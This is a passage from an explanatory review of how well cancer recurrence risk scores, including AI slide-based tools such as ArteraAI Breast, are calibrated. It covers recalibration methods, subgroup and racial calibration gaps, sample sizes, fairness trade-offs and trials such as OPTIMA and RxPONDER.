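Nearly all the model's error was in the lower two groups, where it predicted about nine recurrences and two occurred. In the upper two groups, it predicted 26 and there were 28. These figures imply an overall O/E of about 0.84, which looks tolerable but obscures the overprediction in the lower groups. The calibration slope was 2.7, so the predictions were much too compressed.

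The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 1.9 to 46. The model separated the two outcomes almost completely, so a very steep line fitted the data about as well as a moderately steep one. The lower limit is well above 1, which suggests that the compression is real, but 62 patients are too few to show how severe it is.

Miao and colleagues offer several possible reasons. At the second hospital, 84% of patients had adjuvant therapy, compared with 51% at the first, and fewer had chronic hepatitis B. Missing patients may also have distorted the results. Both hospitals recruited until December 2025 and follow-up ended in April 2026, yet every patient without a recurrence had at least 24 months of follow-up. Patients who had surgery after April 2024 could therefore appear in the analysis only if they relapsed, which would make the observed recurrence rates too high.

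The study also compared this model with a simpler one that used only clinical facts. At the second hospital, adding the MRI features very slightly improved the ranking of patients by risk, raising the C-index from 0.886 to 0.892. But it made the predicted percentages a little less accurate, raising the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, from 0.079 to 0.087.

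### The Belgian test of INFLUENCE 3.0

INFLUENCE 3.0 is a Dutch model that predicts recurrence in the same breast or nearby lymph nodes, and new cancer in the opposite breast, within five years of breast cancer surgery. It uses clinical data but no images. Doctors can use it online to help decide how often a patient needs check-ups. *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (van der Vorst, Grimberg and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 8,548 women treated in Leuven between 2000 and 2018. Three of the seven researchers had helped develop the model.

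| Patients | Outcome | Events in five years | ICI, percentage points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,549 without drug treatment before surgery | Local or nodal recurrence | 93 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| The same 7,549 | Cancer in the other breast | 86 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 999 with drug treatment before surgery | Local or nodal recurrence | 28 | 1.9 | 0.83 |
| The same 999 | Cancer in the other breast | 13 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

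van der Vorst and colleagues counted an ICI below one percentage point as good, so three of the four predictions passed. But the risks themselves were tiny. In the larger group, the median predicted risk of cancer in the other breast was 1.7%, and about 1.1% of the women developed one. That is an O/E of roughly 0.67, the same as in the invented example of 12% and 8%. An ICI is hard to judge without knowing the average risk, as the researchers acknowledge.

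This prediction is also almost the opposite of the liver cancer model. Its AUC of 0.53 was close to chance, but its absolute errors were small because nearly every woman had a predicted risk between 1% and 2%. The predicted risk may be adequate for telling a woman roughly what to expect, but it is useless for deciding who needs more check-ups.

The calibration curves lay below the diagonal in most groups, so the predictions were generally too high. This may be partly because recurrence was less common in Leuven, where 1.4% of patients had a local or nodal recurrence within five years, compared with 2.2% of the Dutch patients used to build the model.

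van der Vorst and colleagues think that mild overestimation does little harm here and may be better than underestimation. That seems right for a model that schedules mammograms, where the cost is a few extra appointments. It is harder to accept for a score that influences chemotherapy.

### What is known about the slide-based scores

Mamounas and colleagues assessed the calibration of MI Clarity only in B-42, the trial they used to build it. The average predicted ten-year risk was close to the observed 5.5%, and the calibration slope was close to 1. The agreement in average risk is weak evidence, because a model's average prediction nearly always matches the event rate in the data used to build it. The slope is more informative because it could have revealed overfitting.

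Mamounas and colleagues report no calibration results for TAILORx, where they tested the locked model. The recurrence rates suggest that risk percentages from B-42 would have been inaccurate there. In B-42, low-risk women had a ten-year risk of distant recurrence of 1.9% on placebo and 1.4% on letrozole. In TAILORx, roughly 5% of low-risk women had a late distant recurrence, judging from the number of events and the hazard ratio. They note that late recurrence was more common overall in TAILORx (5.5%) than among node-negative women in B-42 (2.9%). A doctor who used the B-42 figure for a low-risk woman like those in TAILORx would have understated her risk by more than half.

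The Dutch study of PreciseBreast reports discrimination but no calibration slope, intercept or observed-to-expected ratio. The event rates in each risk category allow a rough check. Westenend and colleagues found that 10% of low-risk and 27% of high-risk patients had a recurrence or died, compared with 6% and 24% in the original validation study. Longer follow-up, 8.8 years instead of six, could explain the increase. PreciseBreast gives a score from 0 to 100 that is not a probability, so a score of 58 does not mean a 58% chance of recurrence.

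Calibration can vary considerably between hospitals. In *Diffusion Attention Expert Model for Predicting and Semi-automatic Localizing STAS*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on lung cancer slides to detect tumour cells that have spread through the lung's air spaces, a risk factor for recurrence. Across eight external datasets, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.86, while the Brier score ranged from 0.055 to 0.209. Differences in how common the finding was in each dataset may explain some of that range, but the calibration curves were also close to the diagonal at some hospitals and far from it at others.

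### Observed rates given as a patient's risk

ArteraAI Breast reports the rates of distant metastasis observed in its own validation study. The FDA's summary lists them for four score ranges.

| Score | Validation patients | Ten-year risk of distant metastasis (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 463 | 2.1% (0.9–4.9%) |
| 25 to 30 | 364 | 3.5% (1.8–6.9%) |
| Above 30, below 50 | 341 | 13.1% (9.2–18.6%) |
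| 50 and above | 103 | 27.7% (19.0–39.3%) |

With this approach, the percentages come from real outcomes and are easy to explain. But O/E in the validation study is exactly 1 by definition, and would be 1 even for a worthless score.

Wide score ranges also hide differences between patients. Patients who score 31 and 49 both get a risk estimate of 13.1%, while a patient who scores 30 gets 3.5%. Real risk probably rises more smoothly. Drawing straight lines between the average scores and risks of neighbouring ranges gives a risk of about 5% at a score of 30 and 21% at 49. If chemotherapy prevents 30% of metastases, the expected benefit for a patient just above 30 is 3.9 percentage points using the reported rate, but about 1.6 using the straight-line estimate.

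The next step is to run the locked software on stored slides from another group of patients and compare their outcomes with the rates in the table. The FDA's summary includes no such second cohort, and nobody appears to have published one. For now, the reported rates mostly describe outcomes at the one hospital that supplied 81% of the validation patients.

### Which treatment a stated risk assumes

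A risk of recurrence always depends on treatment. A ten-year risk of 17% could mean the risk with endocrine therapy alone, the risk with chemotherapy as well, or an average over whatever treatments past patients received. Suppose a group's risk is 20% without chemotherapy, chemotherapy cuts it by 30%, to 14%, and half the patients take it. The observed rate will be 17%, which is too low for the patients who decline chemotherapy and too high for those who accept it.

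The 16.6% for ArteraAI Breast's High group is an average of this kind. It combines the 12.4% for patients who had only endocrine therapy with 17.0% for those who had chemotherapy and 44.5% for 38 patients whose treatment was unknown or different. Leaving out those 38 patients would lower the overall figure to about 15%. Doctors tend to give chemotherapy to patients whose cancers look more dangerous, so the higher rate among those patients doesn't mean that chemotherapy failed.

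Absolute risk also depends on whether patients take endocrine therapy. All the patients in Artera's study received it, so the 2.8% risk in the Low group applies to women who take it. If the therapy cuts the risk of metastasis by 40%, a woman who refuses it would have a risk of about 4.7%. In the Dutch PreciseBreast study, 36% of patients had no endocrine therapy, in line with national guidelines for small, node-negative tumours. The rates from the two studies would therefore not be directly comparable even if the endpoints were the same.

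One solution is to make treatment an input. INFLUENCE 3.0 includes chemotherapy, radiotherapy, endocrine therapy and HER2-targeted drugs, so a doctor can enter the patient's actual plan. But the difference between a patient's predicted risk with and without chemotherapy does not measure the benefit of chemotherapy. The model was trained on patients whose doctors chose their treatment, so the difference partly reflects who received it. Miao and colleagues ran into this problem when they added adjuvant therapy to their liver cancer model and found a hazard ratio of 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.46). The therapy may have had no effect, or doctors may have given it to the patients most likely to relapse.

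Randomised trials provide cleaner estimates. TAILORx randomly assigned women with intermediate 21-gene scores to endocrine therapy alone or with chemotherapy, so outcomes in the first group show these women's risk without chemotherapy. In that group, Mamounas and colleagues found that women classed as high-risk by MI Clarity had about twice the rate of late distant recurrence (hazard ratio 2.03). They found no significant difference between risk categories among women assigned to chemotherapy, and suggest that chemotherapy may have narrowed the gap.

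A risk-score report should state the assumed treatment next to the percentage, for example "ten-year risk of distant metastasis with five years of endocrine therapy and no chemotherapy". A doctor can then apply a treatment effect from trials without counting the same benefit twice.

### Recalibration

When a score ranks patients well but gives the wrong percentages, researchers can often correct it without building a new model. In *Incorporation of clinical and biological factors improves prognostication*, a breast cancer survival model had a C-index of 0.82 in 29,727 new patients but greatly underestimated their survival. Five-year survival from breast cancer was 89% in the training patients and 95% in the new ones. After recalibration, the predictions matched the new patients' outcomes well. A convincing test would use another group, since correcting a model on a set of patients almost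 guarantees that it will fit them better.

The methods range from changing one number to refitting the whole model.

| Method | What changes | Ranking | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | All risks move up or down | Unchanged | About 100 recurrences to estimate O/E to within 20% |
| Adjust intercept and slope | Risks also spread out or draw together | Unchanged | Several hundred recurrences across the range of risk |
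| Fit a flexible rising curve | Each part of the range gets its own correction | Unchanged, apart from possible ties | At least 200 patients with recurrence and 200 without |
| Refit the model | The weight of each input | Can change | Enough patients to build a model, plus others to test it |

In the example of 1,000 patients, lowering the intercept by about 0.45 would reduce a predicted risk of 12% to 8%, 5% to 3.2% and 30% to 21.5%. In a Cox model, replacing the baseline risk with one estimated from local patients has a similar effect.

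The liver cancer model's predictions were too high in the lower-risk groups and slightly too low in the higher-risk ones, so lowering every prediction would increase the error in the higher-risk groups. The model needs a new slope as well as a shift, but the 30 recurrences at the second hospital are far too few to estimate the slope. Even with the 299 recurrences in Riley and colleagues' German data, the slope was uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

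Sometimes researchers have to refit the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model that had a calibration slope of 0.63 and overestimated risk in 4,888 Austrian patients. The disease was more common in these patients than in the original data (44% compared with 31%), which might have suggested that the predictions would be too low. Guessing the direction of an error from local disease rates is therefore risky. Refitting the model on a dataset almost as large as the original improved its calibration.

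Recalibration can't fix a score that ranks patients poorly. If researchers recalibrated INFLUENCE 3.0's predictions of cancer in the other breast, nearly every woman in the larger group would get a risk of about 1.1%. Recalibration also applies only to similar patients on similar treatment, and it may need repeating as care changes.

Few hospitals could recalibrate a ten-year breast cancer score on their own. At a risk of 8%, observing 100 recurrences requires following about 1,250 patients for ten years, so hospitals would probably have to pool their data or use a cancer registry. The company would also have to change the software or its report. The change plan that the FDA authorised for ArteraAI Breast covers new scanners and file formats, but not new risk percentages.

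## Calibration across patient subgroups

A score can be well calibrated overall and still give one group of patients the wrong risk. Suppose a score predicts a ten-year recurrence risk of 10% for each of 1,000 patients, 900 in one group and 100 in another.

| Group | Patients | Predicted recurrences | Observed recurrences | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 90 | 81 | 0.9 |
| Smaller | 100 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
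| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The overall ratio is perfect, but patients in the smaller group have nearly twice the risk they are told. If chemotherapy prevents 30% of recurrences, they would expect it to lower their risk by 3 percentage points when it would actually lower it by 5.7. This can happen when the groups differ in something the score doesn't measure, such as how many patients keep taking their endocrine therapy. Errors in smaller groups have less effect on the overall figure, so researchers have to analyse these groups separately.

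### Race in the ArteraAI studies

The FDA requires a subgroup analysis for these devices, and Artera supplied one by race for both of its tools. The FDA reports that African American men in ArteraAI Prostate's Low category had a 9.0% ten-year risk of distant metastasis, compared with 2.9% for other men. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, which reproduces the full decision summary, includes the number of metastases behind each percentage. The table shows these results alongside those from the FDA summary for ArteraAI Breast. The comparison group is all other men for the prostate tool and White patients for the breast tool.

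| Tool and category | African American patients with metastasis | Ten-year risk (95% confidence interval) | Comparison patients with metastasis | Ten-year risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, low | 2 of 36 | 9.0% (1.3–26.3%) | 11 of 492 | 2.9% (1.5–5.2%) |
| Prostate, intermediate | 2 of 26 | 8.7% (1.4–24.8%) | 10 of 188 | 6.3% (3.2–10.8%) |
| Prostate, high | 2 of 10 | 35.6% (1.6–77.2%) | 28 of 134 | 27.4% (18.6–36.9%) |
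| Breast, low | 2 of 77 | 3.2% (0.8–12.3%) | 13 of 718 | 2.8% (1.6–5.1%) |
| Breast, high | 4 of 63 | 6.4% (2.4–16.1%) | 52 of 351 | 20.1% (15.3–26.3%) |

The threefold difference in the prostate tool's Low category rests on two metastases among 36 African American men. At the average rate for that category, about one would be expected. If follow-up was similar, chance alone would produce two or more roughly one time in five. The confidence interval runs from 1.3%, which would comfortably support active surveillance, to 26.3%, which is close to the average risk in the High category. A clinician therefore can't tell whether the tool underestimates risk in African American men. The study also doesn't confirm that the tool ranks these men correctly, because observed risk was almost the same in the Low and Intermediate categories. The FDA describes the categories as "validated" in both groups,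 even though the study had only 72 African American men.

The breast result is in the opposite direction. ArteraAI Breast reports a risk of 16.6% for its High category, but African American patients in that category had an observed risk of 6.4%. At the category's average rate, about eight of these 63 patients would have had metastases, but only four did. The intervals for African American and White patients barely overlap, so this difference looks more certain than the prostate one.

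However, all four metastases happened within five years, so the FDA's estimate and confidence interval are identical at five and ten years. White high-risk patients had another 19 metastases between years five and ten. African American patients may have had no late metastases, or the study may have followed few of them for that long. The usual confidence interval doesn't widen after the last metastasis, even if hardly any patients remain in follow-up, so 2.4–16.1% may greatly understate the uncertainty at ten years.

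If clinicians took the scores at face value, the prostate tool would lead them to undertreat some African American men, and the breast tool would lead them to overtreat some African American women. A clinician can't correct for both with a general rule such as "assume a higher risk for Black patients". For now, it seems that neither tool's percentages have been tested adequately in these patients.

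The development data don't establish whether the tools are well calibrated across racial groups either. Three of the six trials that Artera used to develop the breast tool (ADAPT, PlanB and ABCSG-6) had no race data for any patient. Of the four trials that supplied the training data, only NSABP B-34 recorded race, and it had 169 Black patients with usable slides. The prostate tool's training data included 1,316 African American men, 13% of the total. Including them should help the model learn, but only outcomes in new patients can show whether its risk percentages are right.

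### The 21-gene score in Black women

In 2021, about 17 years after the 21-gene score went on sale, Kent Hoskins and colleagues published a large study of its accuracy by race. They used a US registry of more than 86,000 women, 8% of them Black. Jaber reports in *Oncotype DX Breast Cancer Test May Be Less Accurate for Black Patients* that, among women with node-negative cancer and low scores, Black women were more than twice as likely as White women to die of breast cancer. At intermediate and high scores, they were 1.6 and 1.5 times as likely. The score also ranked Black women by risk less accurately, with a C-index of 0.656 compared with 0.700 for White women (ESMO's *Breast cancer recurrence score less accurate for Black women*). An earlier study from Georgia, *Oncotype DX recurrence score implications for disparities in chemotherapy*, had found a similar gap at low scores, with a hazard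 ratio of 2.47 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.99).

The registry had a median follow-up of only 4.5 years and no information on whether women took their endocrine therapy as prescribed. Jaber notes that Black women are more likely to miss doses or stop treatment. If that explains much of the gap, the score may be about right for a Black woman who takes her tablets, and helping women stay on treatment could do more good than changing the score. Hoskins suggested that the test might need recalibrating but advised against changing chemotherapy recommendations before further studies.

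In a randomised trial, unequal treatment is less likely to explain differences in outcome between groups. RxPONDER randomly assigned women with one to three affected nodes and a 21-gene score below 26 to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy. Abdou, Barlow and colleagues (2025), in *Race and clinical outcomes in hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative, node-positive breast cancer*, found that Black and White women in the trial had similar scores and comparable treatment. But after five years, 91.0% of Black women were free of distant relapse, compared with 95.8% of White women. Adjusting for clinical characteristics, particularly body mass index, reduced the difference. The score therefore probably misses some differences in risk that clinicians could partly measure in other ways.

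Two smaller studies from 2026 found less. In *The Assessment of Race, the 21-Gene Recurrence Score, and Breast Cancer Outcomes*, Petrik, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) followed 766 Black and 1,811 White patients of one health system. Among those scoring 16 or below, Black patients had a 73% higher risk of death from any cause. Recurrence didn't differ significantly, although the registries may have missed some cases.

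Abou Zeidane, Hauk and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic consistency of oncotype DX® molecular assay across racial groups*, found nearly identical five-year recurrence-free survival in Cleveland, 90.7% for African American women and 90.4% for White women. They concluded that the score works consistently across racial groups, which is too strong a conclusion from a study with only 142 African American women. Their adjusted hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 1.25 (interval 0.72 to 2.19), so the study can't rule out the twofold difference that Hoskins and colleagues found in breast cancer deaths.

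*Differences in 21-Gene and PAM50 Recurrence Scores in Younger and Black Women* (2024) offers one possible biological explanation. It tested research versions of two genomic assays on 647 tumours from North Carolina. The 21-gene formula gave more weight to oestrogen-related genes than to genes for cell growth, and growth scores were higher in Black women's tumours. Giving the growth genes more weight improved the predictions without using race.

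The evidence on chemotherapy benefit is more reassuring. Abdou and colleagues found no racial difference in how well chemotherapy worked, and *Prognostic and Predictive Insights From Genomic Assays for Breast Cancer* (2025), a review, reports no apparent difference in the score's predictive value in subgroup analyses of two trials. *JAMA Oncology publication strengthens evidence for Oncotype DX test reliability*, a statement from Exact Sciences, which sells the test, goes further and claims that the test accurately predicts chemotherapy benefit regardless of race.

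A possible exception comes from a registry study described in JNCCN 360 (2024), in which young Black women appeared to benefit from chemotherapy at lower scores than other women. Doctors had chosen who received chemotherapy, so the finding needs confirmation in randomised data.

### Age, nodal status, men and unfamiliar hospitals

Age affects both the risk of recurrence and how much chemotherapy helps. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Use for Hormone Receptor–Positive, ERBB2-Negative Breast Cancer After RxPONDER Trial* reports that TAILORx found no chemotherapy benefit in women over 50 with 21-gene scores up to 25, but a modest benefit in younger women. A researcher told AJMC (2026) that premenopausal women with affected nodes in RxPONDER benefited regardless of their score. *The population-level effects of omitting chemotherapy guided by a 21-gene expression assay*, a simulation of node-positive disease,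 estimated that chemotherapy benefited premenopausal but not postmenopausal women in every racial group examined.

Two women can have the same, correctly calibrated recurrence risk but expect very different benefits from chemotherapy. A postmenopausal woman like those in RxPONDER would have an expected chemotherapy benefit of about zero even if her estimated risk doubled, though the higher risk might strengthen the case for another drug.

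Artera's breast validation study included 201 patients under 50 and 207 with affected nodes. The FDA's summary gives no separate results for either group and doesn't list menopausal status. Age and nodal status are inputs to the score, so the model may have learned their effects, but that doesn't show that its percentages are right for a 42-year-old with two affected nodes. At the study's average ten-year risk of 7.6%, each group would have had about 15 metastases, enough for only a rough check of calibration.

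The clearance covers "adult patients", which includes men, but only 11 of the 1,271 patients were men. Even if none of them had a metastasis, men's true ten-year risk could be as high as about 25%. The rate on a man's report would come almost entirely from data on women. Most breast cancer scores have this limitation for men, and clinicians should tell male patients about it.

Each hospital's patients are also a subgroup, and a score can fail at a hospital that differs from its training sites, as the Nijmegen prostate model did in Brazil. Differences between hospitals can also look like differences between racial groups. For example, if most of the African American patients in Artera's breast study attended a site with shorter follow-up, the shorter follow-up could lower their recorded risk. The FDA's summary doesn't break down results by race and site together, so readers can't check this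 from the published figures.

### How many recurrences a subgroup needs

The formula for the precision of O/E gives a rough answer. If a subgroup has an average risk *p* and *d* recurrences, the 95% confidence interval extends by a factor *f* in each direction, where

*d* ≈ (1 − *p*) × (1.96 / log *f*)².

The table assumes that researchers follow everyone for ten years.

| Precision | Recurrences needed | Patients needed at 3% risk | Patients needed at 16% risk |
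|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 7–8 | 260 | 40 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 20–23 | 760 | 120 |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 65–75 | 2,500 | 400 |

The precision needed depends on the decision. Suppose a patient would accept chemotherapy at a risk of 10% or more. If an estimate of 3% is right to within a factor of 2, the risk is between 1.5% and 6%, so the decision is clear. An estimate of 16% has to be right to within a factor of about 1.5, which gives a range of roughly 11% to 24%. Reaching that precision takes around 8 recurrences in a low-risk category and 20 in a high-risk one, so these are useful minimums. In Artera's breast study, African American patients had two recurrences in the low-risk category and four in the high-risk one.

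About 11% of that study's patients were African American, and 55% of those were in the Low category. With the same mix, a study would need about 4,300 patients to include 260 low-risk African American patients. Recruiting a higher proportion of African American patients would be much more efficient than enlarging the whole study.

Checking whether predictions are too extreme within a subgroup takes still more data. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a worked example in which a standard method required 1,056 patients to validate one model, a number determined by the calibration slope. A Bayesian method that allowed for uncertainty about the model's performance required 1,181. Meeting the same standard in each racial group would require roughly that many patients from each group.

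### Ways to deal with sparse data

Targeted recruitment is the best remedy because it adds the missing information. The North Carolina study included extra Black women and women under 50. Developers of AI scores could do the same with stored slides from hospitals that treat many patients from the groups missing from their data. The drawbacks are cost and the risk that one or two hospitals come to represent an entire group.

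Until those data exist, researchers can pool information across groups. A pooled estimate starts from the assumption that a group's risk is probably close to the overall figure, then moves away from it as evidence accumulates. One simple version is

adjusted O/E = (*a* + observed events) / (*a* + expected events),

where a larger *a* means a stronger assumption that groups are alike. If O/E typically varies by about 30% between groups, *a* is about 11. African American men in the prostate tool's Low category would then get an estimate of 3.6% instead of 9.0%, and African American patients in the breast tool's High category would get 13% instead of 6.4%.

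These estimates are more believable than the raw ones, but they depend on how much we assume groups typically differ. If that figure is 60%, the estimates become 4.3% and about 10%. Pooling can also hide a real difference in a small group, which the subgroup analysis was supposed to find, so researchers should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

Group-specific recalibration adjusts the stated risk separately for each patient group. It works well when each group has a hundred or more recurrences, but badly when a group has only six. Applied to Artera's breast results, it would lower the stated risk for African American patients in the High category from 16.6% to 6.4%. If their true risk is at least as high as that of White patients, as research on the 21-gene score suggests, some of these African American patients would decline treatment that could have helped them.

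The remaining option is to state on the label that the risk is unknown. A report could read, "two metastases among 36 African American men; the ten-year risk could be anywhere from 1% to 26%". This gives the patient less guidance than a single number, but it does not overstate what is known and costs almost nothing to add. It should be the default whenever a group has too few events for a useful estimate, and it would give companies a reason to collect more data.

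### Whether race should be an input

Recalibrating by race makes race an input to the score, and researchers disagree about whether this is justified.

The argument for including race is that leaving it out can make predictions less accurate for the patients the omission is meant to protect. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared four models in 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and several measures of fairness.

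*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compares a model used to plan breast screening with a version that omits race. The original model was accurate on average for both Black and Asian women. The version without race predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers than occurred in Black women and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share classed as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% with the original model to 47.5% without race.

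Including race in a model can also help when medical records are less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares colorectal cancer models with and without race. The model with race can weight a recorded family history differently for Black and White patients, which matters if doctors record family history less completely for one group.

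Opponents of racial adjustment say that race is a social category and a crude proxy for ancestry, income or quality of care. The adjustment assigns every Black woman the average effect of problems she may not have. If Black women's higher risk comes partly from interrupted endocrine therapy, for example, the adjustment would overstate the risk of a Black woman who never misses a dose. It is also unclear how to apply it to patients of mixed heritage, and it can make unequal outcomes look biological.

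AI recurrence scores could repeat a problem from kidney medicine, where older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function. This could delay specialist care or a place on the transplant list. In 2021 a US task force recommended a formula that does not include race.

The case for including race is strongest when a large dataset shows that omitting it causes serious errors, as in the screening model. The case is weak for the ArteraAI tools because the data are too sparse to show even which direction a correction should go. Measuring the underlying causes would be better than either including or omitting race. Endocrine therapy use, body mass index and growth-gene activity are candidates, and a doctor can act on the first two. Developers still need to record patients' race to check calibration, whether or not the score uses it.

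### Equal calibration and equal error rates

Some people consider a score fair if its predicted risks are equally accurate in every group. Others want equal error rates, so that patients whose cancer will return are equally likely to be missed whatever their group. When recurrence is more common in one group, a score generally can't meet both standards.

In this invented example, "low" means a 5% risk and "high" means a 20% risk in both groups, and both percentages are exactly right.

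| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low category | 800 patients, 40 recurrences | 500 patients, 25 recurrences |
| High category | 200 patients, 40 recurrences | 500 patients, 100 recurrences |
| Overall risk | 8% | 12.5% |
| Patients with recurrence who were classed as low | 40 of 80 (50%) | 25 of 125 (20%) |
| Patients without recurrence who were classed as high | 160 of 920 (17%) | 400 of 875 (46%) |

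Group B has more high-risk patients, so the score catches more of its recurrences but also labels more of its recurrence-free patients as high risk. Changing the cut-off for one group could narrow the gap, but "high" would then mean different risks in the two groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups have the same overall risk or the predictions are perfect.

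For decisions about cancer treatment, calibration should usually come first. If chemotherapy works equally well in both groups, a woman with a 20% risk has the same reason to consider it in either one, and she needs an accurate percentage to weigh against the side effects. Error rates are still worth reporting because half of the recurrences in group A occur in patients with low-risk scores, and developers could look for information that would identify some of these patients.

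## Randomised trials and the benefit of treating by the score

A well-calibrated score can show that a woman's risk of distant metastasis is 15%, but not how much chemotherapy would lower it. Applying a standard reduction, such as 30%, to her risk assumes that the drugs work equally well in everyone. High-risk tumours might resist chemotherapy or respond to it unusually well.

The ASCO Post's *Two Methods Studied in Defining Prognosis for Patients* reports on SWOG 8814, a trial of chemotherapy in postmenopausal women with affected lymph nodes. In this trial, the SET2,3 index, which measures how sensitive a tumour is to endocrine therapy, added prognostic information to the 21-gene score but did not predict who benefited from chemotherapy.

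Using an accurate score also won't improve patients' outcomes if doctors already give chemotherapy to nearly all the women it rates as high risk and to few of the others.

### Ways to test whether a score helps

The most direct test of treating by the score is to randomly assign patients to score-guided treatment or usual care and compare their outcomes. This comparison measures the whole effect of introducing the score, including what happens when doctors ignore it. The design is inefficient, however, because many patients would get the same treatment in either arm. If the score changes treatment for one patient in five, and those patients gain 3 percentage points, the two arms will differ by only 0.6 points.

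Researchers can randomise only patients whose score disagrees with the usual criteria. In MINDACT, 2,142 of 6,693 women had conflicting results from MammaPrint and a clinical risk calculation, and were randomly assigned to have one result or the other guide the decision about chemotherapy. TAILORx and RxPONDER instead randomised treatment among women whose 21-gene scores fell in a range where doctors were unsure how to treat them.

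A much cheaper option is to run a locked score on stored slides from a finished trial that randomised the treatment itself. Researchers then fit a model such as

log(hazard) = baseline + *a* × chemo + *b* × score + *c* × chemo × score,

where "chemo" is 1 for patients assigned to chemotherapy and 0 for the rest. If *b* is above zero, the score is prognostic. If *c* is zero, chemotherapy reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every score. The interaction test checks whether *c* differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

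Papers often report that chemotherapy had a significant effect in high-risk patients but not in low-risk patients, without running an interaction test to check whether the effect differs between the groups. The low-risk group may have had too few recurrences to show an effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect of chemotherapy takes roughly four times as many recurrences as detecting the overall effect. Many finished trials are too small for this, so a non-significant interaction test doesn't rule out a real difference.

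Physician's Weekly describes RSClinN+, a calculator for node-positive disease that combines the 21-gene score with clinical information. In postmenopausal women, the benefit of chemotherapy depended on the score (P = .016). The estimated absolute benefit rose from under 0.1 percentage points at a score of 0 to 21.5 points at a score of 50. In premenopausal women with scores of 25 or lower, the benefit did not vary significantly with the score.

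### The standard set by genomic assays

Four large trials have tested whether patients with favourable genomic results can skip chemotherapy. Their endpoints differ, so the percentages can be compared only within each row.

| Trial and patients | Endpoint | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx: node-negative, 21-gene score 11–25 | Invasive disease-free survival, 9 years | 83.3% | 84.3% |
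| MINDACT: high clinical risk, low MammaPrint risk | Distant metastasis-free survival, 8 years | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| RxPONDER: postmenopausal, 1–3 nodes, score up to 25 | Invasive disease-free survival, 5 years | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| RxPONDER: premenopausal, 1–3 nodes, score up to 25 | Invasive disease-free survival, 5 years | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| OPTIMA: high clinical risk, low Prosigna score | Invasive breast cancer-free survival, 5 years | 93.6% | 94.8% |

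The OPTIMA trial tested score-guided treatment directly, using Prosigna, a 50-gene assay, in 4,429 people aged 40 or over with up to nine affected nodes. Its first results came out at the American Society of Clinical Oncology meeting in May 2026. CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that everyone in the control arm was assigned chemotherapy followed by endocrine therapy. In the score-guided arm, only patients scoring above 60 were assigned chemotherapy, and about two-thirds scored 60 or lower. The researchers did not disclose the scores, according to The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial Shows Noninferiority for Test-Guided Chemotherapy Decisions* (2026). Patients who had chemotherapy therefore couldn't tell whether a high score was the reason.

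In OPTIMA, five-year invasive breast cancer-free survival was 90.3% with score-guided treatment and 91.8% with standard chemotherapy. The trial still succeeded because it was a **non-inferiority** trial, which aims to show that any loss from the new approach is smaller than a margin the researchers fix in advance. OPTIMA's margin was 3 percentage points, and the whole confidence interval for the loss, not just the best estimate, had to lie below it.

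The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.03 (90% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.25). The upper end corresponds to a loss of about 2 percentage points, well inside the margin. The five-year percentages are less reassuring, since their confidence intervals are compatible with a loss of roughly 3.4 points. The hazard ratio is more precise because it uses all the follow-up, whereas 63% of patients had been followed for less than five years. The result should become much more certain as more of them reach five years.

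About half of the 1.5-point gap seems to have come from patients with high scores, who were assigned chemotherapy in both arms, so that part was probably due to chance. Among patients with low scores, the gap was 1.2 points. Robert Stein, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026) that chemotherapy would prevent at most two recurrences for every 100 of these patients treated. Some patients would accept chemotherapy for a gain of 1 or 2 points, so a non-inferiority result doesn't mean that everyone would choose to forgo it.

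The evidence is much weaker for premenopausal women and patients with four to nine affected nodes, although Stein also describes the findings as covering them. In patients with four to nine nodes and low scores, the hazard ratio was 1.19 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 2.29). The upper end would mean a loss of about 8 points after five years. The equivalent figure for premenopausal women is about 3.5 points. Extending the main result to these patients is reasonable only if one already believes that chemotherapy works similarly in all tumours with low scores.

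Chemotherapy works partly as endocrine therapy because it often shuts down the ovaries, which lowers oestrogen. This may explain why it benefited premenopausal women in RxPONDER, few of whom took drugs to suppress their ovaries. OPTIMA helps test this explanation because it included these drugs in premenopausal women's endocrine therapy. Chemotherapy's apparent benefit in these women was small.

Jame Abraham, an oncologist who did not present the trial, told The ASCO Post that the four trials gave remarkably consistent results. He added that some would consider four years of follow-up too short for this cancer. Stein replied that most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears within five years. MINDACT gives some reason for caution, because the gap between its arms was wider at eight years than at five.

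### An AI estimate of the 21-gene score

In *Deep learning on histopathological images to predict breast cancer recurrence risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a patient's 21-gene score from her slide and hormone receptor results, whereas most developers train theirs to predict recurrence itself. They trained it on 5,877 TAILORx patients and tested it on another 2,407. They classed an AI score below 16 as low and a score of 26 or more as high.

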